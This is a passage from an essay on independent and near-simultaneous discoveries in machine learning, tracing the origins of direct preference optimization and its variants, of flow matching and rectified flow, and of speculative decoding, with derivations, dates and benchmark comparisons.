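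This history somewhat favours the sceptics. If researchers had published the next idea by 2021 but took more than three years to make it standard, something other than ideas was probably holding them back, such as computing power or the quality of the underlying models. In that case, spreading the players' trick in 2020 would have brought the later models forward by much less than 16 months. But researchers may have spent those years on experiments that each had to wait for the one before, in which case an earlier start would have brought every later step forward. Laboratory records of when researchers first tried such training, and why it failed or succeeded, would show which happened.

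## Direct preference optimization and the methods like it

Before AI companies used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, they used it to make language models give answers that people like. The standard method was expensive and hard to tune, and between January and May 2023 at least five research groups published simpler ones. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford University posted in May. All five methods address the same problem, but only one of the other four shares DPO's central idea, and it also came from Stanford.

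### Learning from pairs of answers

These methods train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

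A model trained only to raise its score would write the same few high-scoring texts over and over. Developers therefore penalize it for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) calculated in *SLiC-HF* that this takes four times as much memory for weights as their method. The language model also has to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. An obvious alternative is to train the language model directly on the pairs, making each preferred answer more probable and each rejected one less so. The difficulty is deciding how much to adjust the model for each pair and when to stop.

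### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived an answer from the objective of RLHF itself. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward of answer y, π(y) the probability that the model in training writes it, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference model does. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

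where both averages run over the answers that the model in training writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart, and the number β sets how heavily it counts.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

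The formula looks useless in practice, because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for choices between two options that dates from 1952 and that developers already used to train reward models. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

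P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute. If w is the answer the person preferred and l the one they rejected, the DPO loss for the pair is

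−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

and training adjusts π to make the average loss as small as possible.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z is 1.86, and the best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z (0.62), so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the rewards.

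The gradient of the loss also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly than to pairs it already ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models continued film reviews and a classifier supplied the true reward for positive sentiment. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. In another, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over ones written by people about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time.

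### How much was already in print

Nearly all of this was already known. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune language models in 2017, and in 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues describe the exact solution as "straightforward to show" and credit it to earlier work.

Anyone working on RLHF could have read the solution a year before DPO. In May 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) published both the objective and the formula for π* in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with a proof in an appendix. They wanted to explain why the penalty works. Without it, the best model always writes the single highest-scoring text. The penalty makes training resemble Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning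 Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the risks of advanced language models, restated the result in February 2023, three months before DPO.

Korbak and colleagues stopped short of DPO because they took the reward as given. They divided RLHF into training the reward model and training the language model, and analysed only the second, so they had no reason to solve for the reward. DPO required going back to the preference data and treating the reward as the unknown.

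The cancellation was also already known. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "well-known" property of the model. Their contribution was therefore to rearrange one known formula and substitute it into another, which takes a few lines of algebra.

But a step that takes a few lines to write can still be hard to find, and DPO, like Ogburn and Thomas's electric railway, may look inevitable only in hindsight. RLHF in this form had existed since 2019, and the solution had been published for language models in May 2022. As far as is known, nobody published the last step over the next year, although the objective was widely used.

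Demand may explain part of the wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a capable model that researchers elsewhere could fine-tune. Many more people then had a reason to want a simpler way to do what RLHF does. These releases are a plausible shared trigger for the burst of simpler methods that spring, but no part of DPO's derivation came from them.

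### Four other methods from early 2023

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, were the first of the five, in January. They worked at Seoul National University and the South Korean internet company NAVER, mainly on simulated robots. In their data, people compare two short stretches of a robot's behaviour. The method, DPPO, measures the average distance *d* between the actions in each stretch and the actions that the model would have taken. Training then brings the model closer to the preferred stretch than to the rejected one. Apart from a term that stops the model drifting away from both, the loss is

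−log σ(d(l) − d(w)).

This has the same form as DPO's loss, with distances where DPO has logarithms of probability ratios. An and colleagues borrowed the form from contrastive learning, a family of methods that pull similar examples together and push different ones apart, and picked a simple distance. They did not derive the loss from the objective of RLHF. Their loss has no reference model, and they train a separate network to predict preferences for unlabelled behaviour. DPPO averaged 78.8 across six walking and running tasks, compared with 67.8 for the better of two methods that learned a reward. It is another solution to the problem that DPO addresses. The paper's October 2023 revision calls DPO "concurrent", although DPO appeared four months after the paper's first version.

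In April, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, proposed ranking several answers to each prompt. The answers can come from the model itself, from other models or from people. The method scores each answer by its average log probability per token, written p, and charges a penalty of

max(0, p(l) − p(w))

whenever a worse answer scores higher than a better one. It also fine-tunes the model on the best answer. The authors, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, reported that this took only 30 lines of code on top of ordinary fine-tuning. In 100 human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48.

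RRHF removes reinforcement learning and has no reference model in its loss, but it can still use a reward model, which did the ranking in most of the experiments. Yuan and colleagues took the ranking idea from BRIO, a 2022 method that trained summarisers to give higher probability to summaries closer to a human-written one. RRHF is therefore another answer to the problem, and it is mathematically further from DPO than DPPO is.

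SLiC-HF came from Google in the middle of May. Its authors had already developed SLiC, a method for summarisation similar in purpose to BRIO, and now replaced its measure of similarity with human preferences. Their loss for a pair is

max(0, δ − log π(w) + log π(l)),

plus a term that keeps the model close to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty disappears once the preferred answer's log probability exceeds the other's by the margin δ. Zhao and colleagues tried a version with no reward model, which is the same task that DPO performs. A separate ranking network preferred its summaries to human-written ones 83 per cent of the time. The figure was 86 per cent when that network also chose the training pairs from the model's own summaries. The direct version was less stable, because its summaries kept getting longer and training never settled. The researchers had to use the ranking network to choose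 a good point at which to stop, so even this version was not entirely free of a second model.

SLiC-HF and RRHF are more like each other than either is like DPO. Both take a ranking loss from summarisation and apply it to human preferences, and they came from different companies about five weeks apart. SLiC-HF does not cite RRHF, and it extends SLiC, an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues. The two are probably twin papers in their general idea, with BRIO and SLiC as earlier work available to both groups.

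The nearest relative of DPO is Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), also from May. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, wanted to train robots on preferences without a reward model. Their method uses the Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect from taking an action *a* in a situation *s* and then carrying on as usual. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function from the rewards. Hejna and Sadigh ran the calculation backwards. If V is the total reward to expect from the next situation and γ is a discount for later rewards, then

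r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V.

They substituted this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and trained the Q-function directly on the preferences. Like DPO, their method expresses the reward through something the algorithm has to learn anyway, and then fits that to people's choices.

With a KL penalty the two methods become even closer. A language model that writes one answer and stops has no next situation, so its reward is simply Q. The best model in Hejna and Sadigh's version with the penalty is then

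π*(y) = π₀(y) e^((Q(y) − V)/β),

which is the solution from DPO's derivation, with V equal to β log Z. Solving for Q and subtracting one answer from the other removes V and gives DPO's loss. Hejna and Sadigh state that their method "recovers" DPO in this setting.

| Method | Public in 2023 | What the loss compares | Relation to DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPPO | January | Distance from each stretch of behaviour | Another answer |
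| RRHF | April | Log probability per token | Another answer |
| SLiC-HF | May | Log probability of the whole answer | Another answer |
| IPL | May | Rewards implied by a Q-function | Same general idea, in robotics |

Everyone who worked on IPL and DPO was at Stanford, so IPL is not good evidence of independent discovery. The version of IPL with the KL penalty builds on an algorithm that Joey Hejna had written with Stefano Ermon, who also co-wrote DPO. IPL's remark about recovering DPO appears in a November 2023 revision, so Hejna and Sadigh may have noticed the connection only after reading DPO. The two groups may still have reached the idea separately, but they shared a background in a kind of reinforcement learning in which people routinely convert between rewards, Q-functions and optimal behaviour.

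### Follower papers and the common margin

After May 2023, DPO became the usual starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large literature of variants and applications. IPO came out in October 2023, and KTO, ORPO and SimPO followed in the first half of 2024. IPO changes the loss so that training is less likely to push the model's probabilities to extremes. KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. ORPO and SimPO both drop the reference model. ORPO also combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning, and SimPO divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length.

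All four are follower papers written to change part of DPO, but their dates alone don't show this. IPO appeared five months after DPO, a shorter gap than between the scratchpad paper and "Let's think step by step". Someone who counted similar methods without checking what the researchers had read could list twenty versions of DPO and conclude that twenty groups had discovered it independently.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed how little separates some of these methods. They defined the margin of a pair as

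ρ = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)),

which measures how much further the new model favours the preferred answer than the reference model did. A loss is then a function of βρ. DPO uses the logistic function log(1 + e^(−βρ)), SLiC the hinge max(0, 1 − βρ), and IPO the square (βρ − 1)². The table gives their values when β is 1.

| Margin | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
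| −1 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.00 |

At a margin of 0.3, the three losses have similar values, and all of them fall as the margin grows. But training depends on the slope, and here the squared loss is more than three times as steep as the logistic loss, despite its lower value. The losses differ more after the margin reaches 1. The hinge loss then stays at zero and no longer affects training, while the squared loss pulls the margin back towards 1. The logistic loss keeps falling slightly however large the margin gets. If people always prefer one answer to another, DPO can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the margin without limit. IPO was designed to fix this failure.

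SLiC fits this scheme only after some changes. Zhao and colleagues' loss has no π₀, so it matches the hinge in the table only if the reference model assigns both answers the same probability. Tang and colleagues also leave out SLiC's fine-tuning term. Their scheme shows that the methods can be put in a common form, but Zhao and colleagues did not have that form when SLiC-HF appeared in May 2023.

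The three functions are standard losses for training a program to sort examples into two classes. Tang and colleagues listed three more from the older statistical literature that nobody had yet turned into a method for preferences. Given DPO's derivation, a researcher could create a new method by picking a loss from a textbook. This makes many of the variants highly replaceable, but it isn't evidence that the derivation was, because creating variants this way depends on it.

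Tang and colleagues also qualified the derivation. The ideal solution for any of these losses is the best model for RLHF with a reward model trained on the same loss. In a real training run, however, the loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model writes. The two restrain the model differently, so DPO can drift in ways that its equivalence to RLHF would seem to rule out.

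### How much the variants differ in practice

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the different losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and staying close to the reference model when each had a suitable β. Two later comparisons covered more methods and reached similar conclusions, with some exceptions.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods after tuning each one separately. They gave every method the same preliminary fine-tuning and its own version of β, even ORPO, which originally had neither. In one experiment, the preliminary fine-tuning alone raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 for DPO. In a comparison of the published recipes, DPO would have looked better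 than ORPO mostly because of the training procedure.

The results depended more on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do this, while the other four methods push each answer's score up or down separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first four scored between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, and the other four scored between 13.5 and 17.3. On an easier summarising task with a smaller model, seven of the eight methods won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, and the eighth won 87 per cent. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that methods which score answers separately use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which does not improve the ranking.

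*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8 per cent, two points above DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss typically changes the score by about 1 point, while the size of the model changes it by about 50, and notes that an earlier study found much the same for variants of generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator.

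This result is weaker than it sounds, because with only five runs per method the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points on average but didn't reach the corrected threshold for significance. Li also used the same settings for every method, although the best settings differ between losses, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems, a narrower task than the one these methods were designed for. Still, the two studies have different weaknesses, and neither found a variant that reliably beats DPO.

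Restoring what DPO removed may bring larger gains. Some newer methods alternate between generating answers, labelling them with a separate preference model, and training on the results. These methods usually outperform DPO trained on a fixed dataset. In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that the separate preference model is a key reason. In May 2023, Google's group had already found that SLiC-HF did slightly better with its ranking network than without it. Li similarly found that a reinforcement learning method beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

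### Was DPO replaceable?

RLHF itself may or may not have been inevitable, but once it was widely used, a simpler version was an obvious goal because RLHF was expensive to run. Researchers in South Korea, China and the United States produced five methods in five months, which is good evidence that someone would have found a simpler version without the DPO team. Before DPO appeared, developers who wanted to avoid PPO could use RRHF, available in April, or SLiC-HF, which could train directly on preference pairs. These methods are different inventions grouped under a broad name, which was Schmookler's complaint about the steamboats, but that may not matter to a developer who only needs a working method.

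The substitutes also had to be good enough, and here the evidence is indirect. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 did not include RRHF or SLiC-HF in their original forms, and most of the variants they did include keep DPO's reference model. SimPO is the most informative exception. Its loss is

−log σ(βp(w) − βp(l) − γ),

where p is the log probability per token, exactly as in RRHF, and γ is here a target margin. RRHF's authors could have reached it by replacing their hinge with the logistic function and adding a margin, a feature that BRIO already had. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests SimPO performed about as well as DPO. So a competitive method was only a couple of standard changes away from one that was public in April 2023, by a route that does not need DPO's derivation. SimPO's authors did have DPO to start from, and without it people might have taken longer to try those changes.

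There is much less evidence that anyone else was about to find the derivation. Only IPL came close, and it came from the same university and drew on some of the same earlier work. Hejna and Sadigh named language models as a direction for future research, so they or a reader might have worked out the special case within months. But the solution had been in print for a year, and no one else had published the step. The derivation may be a forestalled multiple, but the record after May 2023 is not enough to tell.

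Without DPO, someone training a model in 2023 would probably have used somewhat less convenient methods for a few months. The setback to theory could have lasted longer. RRHF and SLiC-HF worked in experiments, but the papers introducing them had not shown that they had the same target solution as RLHF. The DPO paper showed this for its own method, and Tang and colleagues used the connection to explain what the different loss functions had in common.

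## Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants

Between 7 September and 6 October 2022, three groups published the same method for training image generators. A University of Texas group called it rectified flow, a New York University group called it stochastic interpolants, and a group at Meta and Israel's Weizmann Institute called it flow matching. The papers have no author in common and derive the method in different ways, so this is probably the clearest case in deep learning of three independent discoveries. By contrast, nobody outside Stanford is known to have been close to deriving DPO.

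### Carrying noise to data

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. If the numbers are random, the image looks like TV static. Generators of this kind start from static and gradually shift the numbers until they form a picture like those in the training data. At each moment, a neural network supplies the velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each number should move.

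To train the network, a program draws random noise x₀, a real image x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise and the image:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the finished image at t = 1. A point that travels between them in a straight line at constant speed always has the velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives x_t and t, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

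‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²,

where v is the network's prediction.

For an "image" that is a single number, let x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 3. At t = 0.25 the point is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the target is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving at a speed of 4 for the remaining 0.75 units of time covers a distance of 3, so the point arrives at x₁ = 3.

The difficulty is that many lines pass through the same point, and nothing in the network's input identifies the right one. Suppose the data contain only the numbers −3 and 3, equally often. A point at 0 when t = 0.25 may be on its way from −1 to 3, but it may equally be on its way from 1 to −3, which gives a target of −4. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the possible targets, weighted by how likely each line is:

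v(x, t) = average of x₁ − x₀ over all pairs with x_t = x

At 0 the average is 0. If the noise follows the standard bell curve, the line to 3 is more than twice as likely as the line to −3 at 0.3. The average there is about 1.1, so the point moves further right. Starting points above zero therefore end at 3 and those below zero end at −3, which reproduces the equal shares in the data.

This works in general because the averaged velocity carries the same amount of probability into and out of every region as the separate lines do. The moving points therefore have the same distribution as the mixtures at each time, and at t = 1 the mixtures are the data. If the network learned the averaged velocity perfectly from a finite set of images, it would only reproduce those images. A real network produces new images because it smooths over the gaps between its examples.

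To generate an image, the program starts from random noise, then repeatedly uses the network to compute a velocity and takes a small step along it. Each step requires a full run of the network, so paths that need fewer steps take less computation.

Continuous normalizing flows, an older family of models, also learn a velocity, but training them required repeatedly simulating the whole path between noise and data. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added by a random process, avoided that simulation and became the leading image generators between 2020 and 2022. The new method also avoided the simulation, and it did not need the random process.

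### Three routes to the same target

In *Flow Straight and Fast*, posted on 7 September 2022, Liu, Gong and Liu started from the general problem of turning samples from one collection into samples from another, such as noise into cat faces or human faces into cat faces. They wanted straight paths because a program can follow a straight path exactly in a single step. But lines between randomly paired points cross, and a flow has only one velocity at each place and time, so its paths cannot cross. The trained flow instead swaps destinations where the lines cross, and its paths bend.

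Liu and colleagues' own contribution was reflow, a way to straighten these paths. Reflow runs the trained flow to collect pairs of noise and generated image, then trains again on the straight lines between those pairs. These lines cross less often, so the new flow is straighter. They also proved that rectifying a set of pairs never increases the average of any convex function of the displacement between paired points, such as distance or squared distance.

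They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. With a single step, the original flow scored 378. At t = 0 the input is pure noise with no information about the image, so the best prediction points to the average of the whole dataset, and one step lands there. One round of reflow brought the score down to 12.21, and further training for one-step generation brought it to 4.85. The best earlier one-step generator with a similar network had scored 8.91, though StyleGAN-XL, a different kind of model, had reached 1.85. With more than 100 steps, however, reflow worsened the score from 2.58 to 3.36, because errors build up when a model learns from another model's output.

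Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, took a route closer to physics. Michael Albergo worked at New York University's centre for cosmology and particle physics, and Eric Vanden-Eijnden at its mathematics institute. In their paper of 30 September, they treated the mixtures of noise and data as a fluid whose density changes over time. The probability current measures how much of this fluid passes each point, and dividing it by the density gives the velocity. Nobody can easily calculate either quantity for images, but they proved that the velocity minimises the average of

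|v|² − 2v · (velocity of the chosen path),

which a program can estimate from samples. This is the squared error from before, minus a term that the network cannot affect.

Their theory allows any smooth path between noise and data. The straight line is one option, but for their experiments they chose a curve:

x_t = cos(πt/2) x₀ + sin(πt/2) x₁

They also found a check on training. Even a perfect network has some squared error left, as when the same input has targets of 4 and −4 and the best answer is 0, so the error alone doesn't show whether training has finished. In their version, the loss at the optimum equals minus the average squared velocity, so a program can monitor whether the two agree. On a 43-dimensional dataset, each pass through the training data was up to 400 times faster than with FFJORD, a continuous flow trained the older way.

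In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues, who had worked on continuous normalizing flows, wanted to train them without simulation. A network could learn the velocity that carries noise to the whole dataset if that velocity were known, but nobody can compute it directly. They defined an easily computed velocity for each image and proved that training on these velocities has the same gradient as training on the unknown one. A similar result from 2011, which underlies the training of diffusion models, inspired this approach.

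Their paper appeared on 6 October. It covered a broad family of paths that includes those of diffusion models, so they could compare paths while keeping the network the same. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, straight paths gave an FID of 14.45 with 138 runs of the network per image. A diffusion path gave 16.88 with 187 runs, and a standard diffusion model 17.36 with 264. Their straight path stops at a tiny blur of width σ around each image:

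x_t = (1 − (1 − σ)t)x₀ + t x₁, with target x₁ − (1 − σ)x₀

The table applies all three versions to the earlier example, with x₀ = −1, x₁ = 3, t = 0.25 and, for flow matching, σ = 0.01.

| Method | Public in 2022 | Path | Point | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectified flow | 7 September | Straight | 0 | 4 |
| Stochastic interpolants | 30 September | Cosine and sine | 0.22 | 4.95 |
| Flow matching | 6 October | Straight, with a small blur | −0.0025 | 3.99 |

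### How closely the papers agree

All three groups found the general method of choosing a path from noise to data and training a network to predict the velocity along it. Two of them preferred a straight path, and the third had a theory that includes it. As far as is known, only one group found reflow.

Later researchers have mostly ignored these differences. A 2024 tutorial at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, presented the straight-line formula as the simplest version of flow matching and credited all three papers. *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) attributes rectified flow to "multiple concurrent works". Shared credit is fair for the general method, but it makes the original papers look more alike than they were.

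### Were the groups independent?

Each group later acknowledged the others. The conference version of rectified flow describes the general idea as "concurrently proposed", a revision of the interpolants paper calls the other two "co-incident works", and the flow matching paper also describes the other two as concurrent. These labels are weak evidence of independence, and the groups' earlier research is more informative.

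Yaron Lipman and several of his coauthors had already tried twice to train flows without simulation. Their 2021 method needed integrals that were hard to estimate for large images, and their July 2022 method had biased gradients. Flow matching fixed both problems. Vanden-Eijnden had worked on maps between probability distributions since at least 2010, and in June 2022 he and Nicholas Boffi published a related method for computing probability flows. Both groups had therefore made substantial progress toward their methods before the Texas preprint came out.

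The content of the papers also makes copying unlikely. Someone adapting rectified flow would have had little reason to replace the straight line, its main selling point, with a cosine curve. Lipman's group trained its largest model for 500,000 updates of about 1,500 images each, which would have been a lot to plan, run and write up in the four weeks after the Texas preprint. The preprint may still have led the group to emphasise straight paths more, but it had its own reason to choose them from optimal transport theory, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

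The papers' dates are less informative because all three went to the same conference. Liu and colleagues, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, and Lipman and colleagues all presented at ICLR in 2023, and the deadline for full papers was 28 September 2022. Many researchers post a preprint just after submitting, which probably explains why two of the three papers appeared within about a week of the deadline. The six days between those two are almost no evidence of when either group had the idea.

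In October 2022 a fourth group, Kirill Neklyudov and colleagues, posted action matching, which uses snapshots of a population at different times to learn how it moves. It also trains a velocity without simulating trajectories, but it uses a different loss and assumes that the velocity is the gradient of some function. Liu and colleagues call it "different but highly related", so it is better evidence that many people were working in the area than that a fourth group made the same discovery.

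### Two years within reach

The success of diffusion models prompted all three methods. In November 2020 Yang Song and colleagues showed that a diffusion model has an equivalent flow with no randomness, which a program can follow from noise to image. Anyone who read that paper could have asked whether to learn such a flow directly. The other main ingredients were older. Continuous flows with neural networks dated from 2018, and the trick of training on one example at a time dated from 2011.

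The idea was therefore within reach for about 22 months before three groups published it in 29 days. Some researchers came close in that time. In 2021 Stefano Peluchetti proposed random processes that connect noise and data exactly in a finite time, though these kept the randomness that the 2022 methods removed. Interest also grew quickly, and by the summer of 2022 diffusion models were producing striking pictures from written descriptions, but their slowness was a well-known problem. The discovery rate was probably much higher in September 2022 than in early 2021, so a gap measured in that month is weak evidence of how long the idea would have taken two years earlier.

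### An important idea with two spare discoverers

The method became a standard way to train image and video generators. Stability AI used rectified flow for Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, and Black Forest Labs used it for Flux the same year. *Demystifying Transition Matching* (2025) cites Goku, a flow-based video generator from 2025, and other systems that produce 3D shapes, protein structures and materials. The paper also uses flow matching as the baseline for its newer alternative. Research on extensions continued in papers such as *What Does a Stream Model Buy You in Flow Matching?* (2026). Flow matching's share of the commercial market is harder to judge, because companies often don't disclose how they train their generators.

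If the Texas group had never written its paper, the general method would still have appeared 23 days later, and a nearly identical straight-line version 29 days later. This conclusion assumes only that the other groups worked independently, which the evidence supports well. If one of the other two papers had also been missing, the field would still have had the method by 6 October.

Without the Texas group, reflow might have taken longer to appear. The other two papers did not contain it, and Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden (2023) credited the Texas group when they added it to their own framework in *Stochastic Interpolants*. They showed that, with perfect training, the straightened flow sends each piece of noise to the same image as before, and that straight paths do not necessarily give the optimal transport from noise to images. In October 2026, the question of when two rounds of training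 produce straight paths was still the subject of a paper, *Setting Things Straight*. But in March 2023, within six months of the Texas preprint, Song and colleagues introduced consistency models, which gave people who just wanted faster generation another way to produce an image in a single step.

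## Speculative decoding and longer context windows, each invented twice

The three flow matching groups shared a general method but preferred different versions of it. In two cases from language modelling, the discoverers arrived at the same formula. Speculative decoding makes a model generate text faster without changing the probabilities of its output. Researchers at Google published it in November 2022, and researchers at DeepMind did so in February 2023. Position interpolation lets a model process texts longer than any in its training data. A hobbyist and a team at Meta each published it in June 2023.

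### Why writing one token at a time is slow

A language model has to run once for every token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every run reads all the model's weights from memory. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) estimates that a large model can read about a terabyte of data per word. The arithmetic takes much less time. A modern chip can do hundreds of operations for each byte it reads, but a language model usually needs only a few, so the processors are mostly idle.

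That spare capacity could process several tokens at once if they were already known. Given existing text, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can compute in one pass what it would have predicted after each token. Checking a few tokens therefore takes hardly longer than generating one.

In speculative decoding, a much smaller model, called the draft model, guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, and the program keeps them up to the first rejection. This works because many tokens are easy to guess. In "The square root of 7 is 2.646", for example, a small model can copy the 7 from the question, and only the 2.646 needs a better model.

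### A rule that leaves the output unchanged

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simplest check would be to draw a token from each model and keep the guess if the two match, but this rejects many good guesses. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same 100 tokens, the draws match only once in 100 times on average, even though the draft model's probabilities are exactly right.

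Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, found a better rule. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives to it. The program accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

After a rejection, the method draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one, and discards the remaining guesses. If it accepts every guess, it takes one extra token from the large model, using probabilities already computed in the same pass.

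Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4) under the large model and q = (0.9, 0.1) under the draft model. The draft model proposes A too often, so the program accepts A only two thirds of the time, which gives A a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The program always accepts B, which adds 0.1, so it accepts 0.7 of all proposals and rejects 0.3. Since p − q is positive only for B, the program replaces every rejected token with B. This raises B's probability to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the output has exactly the large model's probabilities.

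The same argument works for any number of tokens. The program drafts and accepts x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), which falls short of p(x) by the positive part of p(x) − q(x). Over all tokens, these shortfalls sum to the probability of a rejection, so the replacement draw makes up each one exactly.

If every guess has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft model makes γ guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

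1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

With α = 0.7 and four guesses, this is about 2.8. But if each run of the draft model takes 5 per cent as long as a run of the large one, four guesses add 20 per cent to the time, and the speed-up falls to about 2.3. The formula is approximate because some passages are harder to guess than others.

### Google, DeepMind and their predecessors

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. With a 77-million-parameter draft model, T5-XXL translated English into German 2.6 times as fast as it did alone, and 3.4 times as fast when the program always took the most probable token. A draft model about ten times larger predicted tokens correctly more often but took longer to run, so the speedups were only 1.4 and 1.7 times.

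In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) sped up Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that runs on 16 chips. The chips have to exchange data at every layer, so the group trained a draft model of 4 billion parameters with only 8 layers, to Chinchilla's 80. When the draft model guessed four tokens for each Chinchilla pass, Chinchilla produced news summaries 1.92 times as fast and computer code 2.46 times as fast, probably because code contains many stock phrases. Scores on both tasks stayed about the same.

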